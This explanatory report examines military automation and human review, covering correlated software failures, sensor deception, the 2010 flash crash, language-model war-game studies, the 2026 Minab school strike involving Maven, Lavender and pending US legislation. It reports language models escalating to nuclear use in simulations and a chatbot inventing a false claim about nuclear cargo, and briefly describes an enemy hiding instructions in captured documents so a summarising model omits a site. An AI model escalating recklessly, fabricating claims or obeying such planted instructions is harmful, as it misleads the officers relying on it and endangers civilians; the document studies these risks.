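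False positives do much more damage when the same software runs on many computers. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software identified a normal part of Windows XP as a virus. The software quarantined the file as it would any virus, without needing a user's approval. Affected computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly, and hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations.

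In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This was a software failure rather than a false alarm, but it spread in the same way. The damage took only seconds. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers had to be repaired by hand, so recovery took days.

A fault shared by many machines can be worse than separate faults in each, even when the average number of errors is the same. Suppose 100 ships each have a 1 per cent chance of misclassifying an airliner today. If the errors are independent, the expected number of errors is one, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 10 million. If all 100 ships share a fault that has a 1 per cent chance of appearing today, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 are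 wrong. Installing an update on a few ships first would limit this risk without slowing any decision to fire.

More recent tests cover repair as well as blocking. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems searched software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Working without human help, they found 54 and patched 43, taking an average of about 45 minutes per task. This is good evidence that machines can repair code by themselves, but much weaker evidence for leaving out review. Unlike a program stopping a fast-moving worm, an organisation that has waited 45 minutes for a patch can usually spare a few more to check it.

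### Deceiving the sensors or the model

Error rates from tests mean little once an enemy controls what the system sees. If a classifier gets one image in 1,000 wrong, an enemy who learns which images fool it can show it one of those every time.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how eight US Marines tried to reach a robot without being detected by software that had learned to recognise people walking. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The software detected none of the eight. A person reviewing the same video would have noticed the moving box.

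Human review is less effective when the reviewer sees only the falsified data. In June 2021, false position reports placed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate about two nautical miles from the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. The intrusion would have looked convincing to an officer who checked only the tracking display and not the webcams.

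The Vincennes case shows how the possibility of deception can also make true information useless, because a crew that expects deception has to discount the signs that would identify an innocent aircraft. Flight 655 was transmitting a civilian code and flying inside a civil air corridor. Crowe argued that neither fact could show that it was harmless, because an attacker might use the same code and corridor to disguise itself. The investigation's files included a report of an Iranian aircraft imitating American IFF signals.

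Language models add another route for deception. A model that summarises captured documents may follow instructions that an enemy has hidden in them, for example to leave a particular site out of the summary. An officer who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission. The safeguard in all these cases is to check against a different source, such as a second type of sensor or the original document. Human approval adds little if the reviewer sees only the same corrupted information, particularly given automation bias.

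### When automated systems react to each other

A group of systems can behave disastrously even when each one works as designed. The best-studied example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices, already down about 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

The joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two US market regulators, begins with a large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. A program sold them regardless of price, with a target each minute of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, its target for the next was about 900. If they exchanged 50,000, the target rose to 4,500.

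High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though there were few new buyers. As prices fell, other automated traders stopped trading, which left even fewer buyers, and some shares briefly sold for a penny.

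The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised and began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from their earlier levels. The regulators' explanation is incomplete. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to "spoofing", or placing orders intending to cancel them, so deception may also have contributed to the crash.

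Regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares in June 2010, pausing trading for five minutes if a price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Since 2013 a newer system has prevented trades outside a band around the recent average price. Separate rules halt the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. Pauses can also cause trouble, as on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 halts in individual securities made it harder for traders to price funds that contained those shares.

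Armed forces face a similar problem because each side's automated response is new input for the other side. An example within a single coalition came two days after the loss of the Tornado. According to Cummings and colleagues, a Patriot battery's radar triggered a warning in an American F-16 that a hostile radar was targeting the aircraft, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. One more automatic response from Patriot could have turned this exchange into a fight between allies.

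The comparison with markets fails in several ways. Exchanges could halt all traders at once and cancel trades, but no authority can pause two opposing forces or undo a missile strike. Limited ammunition and distance also slow physical combat, although they do little to slow an exchange of cyberattacks. The 2010 market crisis grew worse when trading programs withdrew, whereas a military crisis usually eases when systems stop acting.

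A force can still build a circuit breaker for its own side. The frigate's system might fire at no more than four targets before the captain has to renew its authority. This would limit the damage from a runaway response, but an enemy who learned of the limit could exploit it by sending a fifth missile. Restarting the system also needs as much care as stopping it. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, keeping the launchers on standby acted as a circuit breaker, and the system fired as soon as an officer took them off standby.

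### Language models in simulated crises

The programs in the flash crash followed fairly simple rules. Language models can reason about an opponent, so researchers have tested whether the models would calm or worsen a crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model each lead an invented country for 14 turns. The copies chose among 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: one neutral, one starting with an invasion and one starting with a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

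They scored each action by its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary diplomacy, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A country's score for a turn was the sum of its actions. These were the results in the neutral scenario, in which nobody had attacked anyone at the start:

| Model | Average score | Nuclear share of all actions | Nuclear actions per simulation |
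|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 7.08% | 20.4 |

Nuclear actions made up only about one in 500 of GPT-3.5's actions, but that still meant more than one per simulation on average. GPT-4-Base had no safety training, and Rivera and colleagues do not regard it as representative of models in normal use. The escalation scores depend on the researchers' weights, under which one nuclear action counts for little more than two conventional attacks. No model significantly reduced its escalation over the course of the simulations.

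These models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a more detailed game between two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Players chose from 30 actions without seeing the numbers used to rank those actions.

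At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In 76 per cent, at least one side escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which included threats, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

The share of games with nuclear use may overstate how often players chose it. The average game had nearly 16 turns and two players, or about 31 choices. If players had an independent 10 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, 96 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. A 10 per cent chance at each choice would still be alarming in a real government.

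Payne also included accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more severe one and notified only that player. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice from a lower, though already extreme, level to the maximum. A system that doesn't choose the most severe action can therefore still escalate far enough for an accident to cause it.

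GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline, usually because it held back. With a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games, and its typical peak level of escalation rose from nuclear signalling to strategic nuclear threats. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the rest of the scenario.

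There are good reasons to doubt that these rates predict what a deployed system would do. The countries were fictional, and the games had winners. Some of Payne's instructions told players that an opportunity might not come again, or described their leader as unpredictable, so some of the aggression may have come from those instructions. No people played the same game for comparison. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge that different prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

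A military system would receive goals and background from its operators, as Rivera and colleagues point out, and some of those instructions would include deadlines. GPT-5.2's record shows that restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another. A more useful test would give the model the instructions, data and powers it would have in service, and put a human staff through the same crisis. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

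## The Minab school strike and other field evidence

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had used Maven Smart System to prepare that day's targets, so the strike has become a central case in arguments about AI and human judgement in war. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most public knowledge of the military's side comes from unnamed officials who spoke to a few news organisations, and many other outlets have repeated their accounts.

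### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015. The school had a website, which the Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes, and it appeared on Google Maps.

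The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of possible targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. The Minab entry still listed a military site, and a person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the entry. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

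In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) attributes this account to a June 2026 Bloomberg report. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times, but adds that the Defense Intelligence Agency was responding to Bloomberg. The newspaper therefore probably carried Bloomberg's article, and the two reports should count as one.

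Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* quotes a US official as saying that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago. That identification is a reason to take the building off the target list, whereas a remark about new walls is only a reason to look again.

### Selection, approval and strike

The Defense Intelligence Agency gave Central Command data that coded the building as a military target, and officers there used that data to create the coordinates, according to people who described the inquiry's preliminary findings to the Times. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site had probably been on a target list already. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, but the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them.

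Torpey writes that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. However, the Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets, and the Post attributes the suggestions to Maven, which Claude partly powered. Nobody has shown publicly what Claude did with this building.

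Legal advisers review proposed targets, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves them. The Pentagon has not said who approved the Minab target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that this was his own assessment.

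Several checks could have stopped the strike:

- *Warnings about old data.* Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which retells an earlier CNN report, places the alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform.
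- *Vetting.* An optional procedure tests the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command used it.
- *Civilian-harm specialists.* Bloomberg's sources said that none of them reviewed the site before the launch. Staff cuts had reduced these teams by about 90 per cent across the Pentagon, and from ten people to one at Central Command. A Central Command spokesman denied the figure of one, TribLIVE reports, but gave no other.
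- *No-strike lists.* Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told Associated Press that the cuts ended its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

The attack on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026). At 10:15 state media announced that schools were closing, and the staff in Minab telephoned parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45. But a father told the Post that he had reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit, and a teacher who survived put the strike at about 11:16. The later time also fits the first social media posts, which appeared shortly after 11:30. Most accounts describe two missiles, though Iran's education ministry said there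 were three.

The death toll varies by source. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified victims by name from dozens of public sources.

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, updated October | At least 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a six-month fetus | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, usual figure | 168 | Reports differ |
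| Iranian state media, early March | At least 175 | Most of the dead |

The UN mission's figures match those of Airwars exactly, so they may not be an independent count. CNN, citing Iranian state media, gives 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. Other reports give 168 as the total, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

### People or software

In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they thought was a common human error. A week later, in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists. In September, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the causes included bad intelligence, outdated satellite images, and too much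 reliance on Maven by some people at Central Command.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines do, because relying too heavily on software is also a human failure. Semafor's sources mostly described how the military normally chooses targets and inferred what had probably happened in Minab. Bloomberg's sources were better placed because they were familiar with the inquiry, but they were anonymous and may have had an interest in who took the blame. Palantir, which built Maven and so also has an interest, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

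The most specific claim about overreliance is that some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions. Torpey adds that why they expected this is unclear. If the claim is true, the users showed automation bias, because they took the lack of an alert to mean that someone or something had checked for these problems.

That claim is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that warnings existed. Perhaps the warnings appeared in a program the users weren't looking at, or the commanders saw them and the analysts did not. The inquiry could settle this by stating which screens showed a warning about the Minab site, and to whom.

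### Would it have happened without AI?

Old data has caused such strikes before. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and US forces mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The Times reports that the planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. The Minab record was also wrong long before the war, and a headquarters working on paper could have copied the same coordinates.

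The timing of the strike mattered as well as the target. Iran closed its schools about half an hour after the war began, so a missile the next day would probably have destroyed an empty building. If Maven's ranking moved the site into the first day, the software contributed to the deaths even though the false label came from people. But older war plans may already have put the naval base in the first wave, since Iran's navy was a top priority for the president, and in that case the software probably made little difference. Comparing the plans from before Maven with Maven's list would show which happened.

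### Did speed remove the chance to catch it?

Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes and that the pace of the opening assault left less time for extra confirmation. Former officials express a similar view in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), saying that the systems largely did what their programmers intended but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

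But the planners had months to check a fixed site like this one. If CNN's sources are right, commanders gave up a chance to catch the error in order to save time, under a deadline that they chose and the software did not require.

Speed can do harm even if nobody hurries, because it increases the number of targets. Suppose one database entry in 500 is really a civilian site and reviewers catch three-quarters of those. A force that strikes 100 targets will hit an average of 0.05 civilian sites by mistake, or one in every 20 such campaigns. A force that strikes 1,000 will hit an average of 0.5, even with equally careful reviewers. If reviewing more targets also means they catch only half, the average rises to one. An inquiry that looked only for signs of haste in the Minab file would miss the part of the risk that comes from the number of targets.

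Investigators would need the computer logs to measure haste itself. The logs could show who opened the Minab file, for how long, and whether anyone re-checked other targets with the same warning. Knowing how long a re-check takes would also help. If an analyst can do one in ten minutes, looking at a recent image might have saved the school with almost no effect on the campaign. But re-checking hundreds of targets would have meant delaying the war or striking fewer of them if each re-check takes two days.

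### Knowledge that never reached the machine picture

The most widely supported claim is that someone had noticed the change. Bloomberg reported the 2019 remarks, the official cited by the Associated Press described the analyst's discovery, and a CNN source said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes but the findings had not reached the database. These sources may overlap, but no published account contradicts them.

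This failed the most basic requirement of human-machine fusion, that human corrections reach the machine's picture of the situation. An officer studying the Maven entry could not have found the analyst's remarks. But the missing link between the two does not fully explain the mistake. A reviewer could also have found the school by searching the internet, or seen the playground in an image from 2018. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the database.

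How much difference the note would have made depends on its wording. Investigators could test this by giving the original target file to officers who have never heard of Minab, attaching the note for half of them, and counting how many in each group reject the target. If most officers approve the target with or without the note, linking the databases would not have been enough.

These explanations can all be true. On the present evidence, the wrong record and the bypassed warnings seem more important than Maven's recommendation. That would change if the inquiry found that commanders felt safe ignoring the warnings because Maven had recommended the site.

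The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, according to Cohen. By early July the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented, while a US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the inquiry's findings until after the November elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covers this plan.

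Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence for the Minab school strike showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and wrote that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". News reports differ on which crime the mission identified. Torpey describes it as launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes the charge of making a civilian object the object of an attack.

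### Central Command's remedy

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

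There is a good case for using more AI here. Computer vision is especially good at comparing new images with old ones, and Albergotti argues that software able to process far more information than analysts can would have been unlikely to miss the school. An automatic comparison with Google Maps would probably have found it.

If 2 of 1,000 planned targets were really civilian sites, and the new check flagged 90 per cent of such sites and 5 per cent of military ones, it would flag about 52 targets. Four analysts spending half an hour on each could examine all 52 in a working day, whereas examining all 1,000 would take 500 hours of work.

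The benefit depends on what people do with the flags. If reviewers caught one of the two civilian sites unaided, the new check reduces the number that get through from one to an average of 0.2, provided that analysts judge every flagged site correctly. But if commanders dismiss the flags for expediency and reviewers have stopped looking at anything else, both sites get through, which is worse than before. CNN's account of people ignoring warnings they already had makes this a serious possibility.

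Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst uses the new check to identify a school but nobody changes the original entry, the same false record can reach another headquarters or be used again in the next war. Replacing the old database and hiring people to maintain it would fix the error at its source, though more slowly. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Post that supplying a model with current and accurate data is "your biggest challenge".

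Public information can also mislead the software. An enemy who knows the software consults online maps could list a missile store as a school. A school with no website might look more like a military site.

Language models can also add new errors. Torpey mentions a separate case in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely stated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded the ship. The chatbot generated this false information itself, whereas the false information in Minab came from a record that people had failed to update. A model that checks targets could likewise generate a false reason to think that a school is a barracks.

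These objections are mostly reasons to limit the AI check's role. It seems safest to use it to flag doubtful targets but never to treat the lack of a flag as confirmation, and to require someone to look at a recent image of any target it flags.

### Somalia after Maven arrived

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common. Shabibi tried to find out by studying an earlier campaign, in an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026. The US military had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for over a decade, mainly against the armed group al-Shabaab. Maven's software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia.

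Shabibi concludes that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so outside researchers cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. They have to rely on when it was introduced.

Timing is weak evidence because other things changed too. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. More strikes can harm more civilians even if each one becomes safer. Suppose 4 of 20 strikes harm civilians in one period and 6 of 50 in the next. The number of harmful strikes rises by half, but their share falls from 20 per cent to 12 per cent.

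The choice of periods can also produce a rise. A quiet year before the software arrived would make almost any later year look bad, and a comparison starting in March 2017 could give a different result from one starting in 2015. Records may also improve, since journalists and monitoring groups find more casualties when they search more thoroughly.

None of this rules out Maven as a cause of the harm. If Maven found the additional targets, it contributed to the additional harm even if each strike was more accurate. Comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules would provide better evidence. If the Pentagon won't release those records, researchers could compare Somalia with a similar US campaign that did not have the software. If civilian harm rose equally in both, Maven's arrival would explain little of the increase.

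The finding that AI did not reduce harm has the same limits, because casualties might have risen further without AI. Still, anyone who says that AI made the strikes more precise should be able to show that a smaller share of them harmed civilians, and the Pentagon has the data to do so.

Some field evidence suggests that Maven's new checks help. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or whether any of the sites turned out to be civilian. An anomaly could be a school, or just a wrong date on an image. Without naming any sites, Central Command could publish how many targets it removed after the software flagged them, and how many of those a second source confirmed as civilian.

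## What counts as human review

By the published accounts, people reviewed the building in Minab several times before US missiles hit it, so a rule that merely required human review would not have saved the school. A review can change the outcome only if the reviewer has five things:

- *Time* to examine the evidence for this particular decision, as well as the machine's conclusion.
- *Relevant information*, including how old the data are and what the machine could not see.
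- *A source independent of the machine*, because a reviewer who sees only the machine's output can do little more than repeat it.
- *Competence* to recognise a mistake, which includes knowing how the machine usually fails.
- *Authority to refuse*, and a refusal that actually stops the action.

Having four of the five may not be enough. Captain Carlson of USS Sides correctly worked out from his own ship's evidence that Flight 655 was an airliner, but he had no authority over the launch.

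### Lavender

Six intelligence officers described Lavender, an Israeli army program, in an investigation published by the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024. They said that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then let staff use the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reporting that operators often treated such recommendations as if they were human decisions.

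The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers are right, the check of a target's sex could catch only one kind of error. Suppose 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, or 3,700, and one in 20 of those was a woman. The check would remove 185 names and leave 3,515 wrong ones. The army's sample showed roughly how often the list was wrong, but not which names outside the sample were wrong. The officers were presumably competent to judge intelligence but had no time to do so. They could formally refuse a target, although some described pressure from superiors to produce more targets.

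Twenty seconds is sometimes enough. The crew of the Carney had at most that long to respond to a ballistic missile, but they mainly needed to know where it was heading. Deciding whether someone belongs to an armed group may require reading phone records and informants' reports, and a man asleep at home does not pose the same immediate threat. Half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 23 weeks for 20 officers working 40 hours a week. An army at war might find that too slow, but it could also have struck fewer people.

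Both accounts may be partly true, since an army can require independent examinations that its officers skip. Computer logs could show how long officers had each file open, which sources they consulted and how many targets they refused.

### An operator who can only veto

A Patriot operator in automatic mode has only seconds to veto a launch, and if the operator does nothing, the system fires.

Suppose 95 missiles and 5 friendly aircraft approach, and the operator correctly identifies 60 per cent of each in time but reaches no judgement on the rest. If the system needs approval to fire, it fires at 57 missiles, lets 38 through and spares all the aircraft. If the operator can only veto, it fires at all 95 missiles and at 2 of the aircraft. The veto is better if a missed missile could sink a ship, but much worse if the targets are people on a list instead of missiles.

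A veto counts as human review only for the objects the operator manages to examine. An army that reports "human supervision" of 100 engagements should also report how many of them a person examined.

### The standards in use

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

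Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not people. If the frigate were American, its automatic missile defence could qualify for the second exemption.

"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that US diplomats defended this vagueness at the United Nations in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. Their argument is reasonable, since a rule strict enough for a planned strike would disable a ship's defences. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

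The directive also has large exclusions. It does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, such as a program that chooses and attacks enemy computers by itself. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which appears to leave out decision-support software such as Maven, even when that software helps choose targets for guided munitions that the directive covers. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief stated in a sworn declaration in June 2026 that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

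Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Its supporters generally mean that a person must understand the weapon, the target and the surroundings well enough to make a real decision, and must be able to intervene. This phrase has no agreed definition either.

In its 2022 policy on AI, Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand.

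The standards differ most clearly in a case like Lavender as the officers described it, where software picks a target and a person approves it.

| Standard | Officer studies independent evidence | Officer approves in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US) | Permitted | Probably permitted, because a person selected the target and the directive sets no minimum for doing so |
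| "Context-appropriate human involvement" (UK) | Permitted | Unclear, because a person is involved but the context may call for more |
| "Meaningful human control" | Permitted | Forbidden on most readings, but no treaty enforces them |

An American officer who approved targets this way could still break the law of war, and the directive requires people who authorise these weapons to use "appropriate care". That requirement gives an investigator a better basis for judging the officer's conduct than the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does, because a single click may satisfy the definition.

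Policy, rather than engineering, can also determine a person's place in the loop. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike. A commander could change such a policy much faster than engineers could build a new drone.

### Proposals in Congress

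In July, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the House of Representatives. The bill would cover AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous weapons. The military would have to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force, and ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. For the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify every target with a second source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Missile defences would be exempt.

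The non-AI check comes closer than most proposals to requiring an independent source, but a source that doesn't use AI can still be wrong. People maintained the database entry that listed the Minab school as a military site, so an officer could have used that entry to "verify" the target. Partly AI-generated data would also pass. A stronger rule would require a recent source that the software had not already used. The word "or" weakens the other requirement too, because "oversight" might mean only a veto.

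The bill would require the Pentagon to report after a year on how much these procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. The Pentagon would not have to report how many of the prevented strikes would have been mistakes, so Congress would learn more about the drawbacks of the checks than about their benefits.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* said the annual defence bill was the most likely place for such limits. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version with detailed rules. Section 1647 would give commanders and operators "ultimate human responsibility", defined as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force, ensure that it is lawful, and understand the weapon's operational context. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds could meet the first requirement but would struggle to understand the operational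 context. Section 1653 would require a clear human chain of command.

The Senate version would also require training in how to question and override AI outputs, which addresses competence. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that systems would have to record the data and logic behind how they select targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026).

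The House passed a less detailed version on 22 July. Its Section 1524 would order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. This would bring software like Maven under the directive, although the Pentagon would write most of the rules itself.

On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text drawn from the two versions. Their announcement does not specify which AI provisions remain. Both chambers normally vote on such a text in December or January.

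The directive may change, because in June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills behind these provisions specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. The bills also do not limit the pace of operations, so an officer could have every power the law requires but face too many targets to use it.

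### Talks between states

In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's reporting. But the parties decide by consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled content or legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

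The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would not bind countries that stayed out. Even a treaty that every major power joined might not cover the Lavender case, because the usual definitions of autonomous weapons exclude those whose targets are approved by a person.

The United States and China have made narrower statements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China called for AI to remain "always under human control" in its account of the meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. The word "involved"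 also sets a weak standard, because it covers even the officer who has only 20 seconds for review.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's reasons

There is no agreed law, so a supplier's contract can set the limit. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered companies selling AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and, Just Security reports, signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI.

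Anthropic said it objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI is not reliable enough for them, so its position could change as the technology improves. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, replied that nobody could foresee every exception the military would need. The "any lawful use" policy also reflects the view that elected governments and the law, not suppliers, should set limits on the armed forces.

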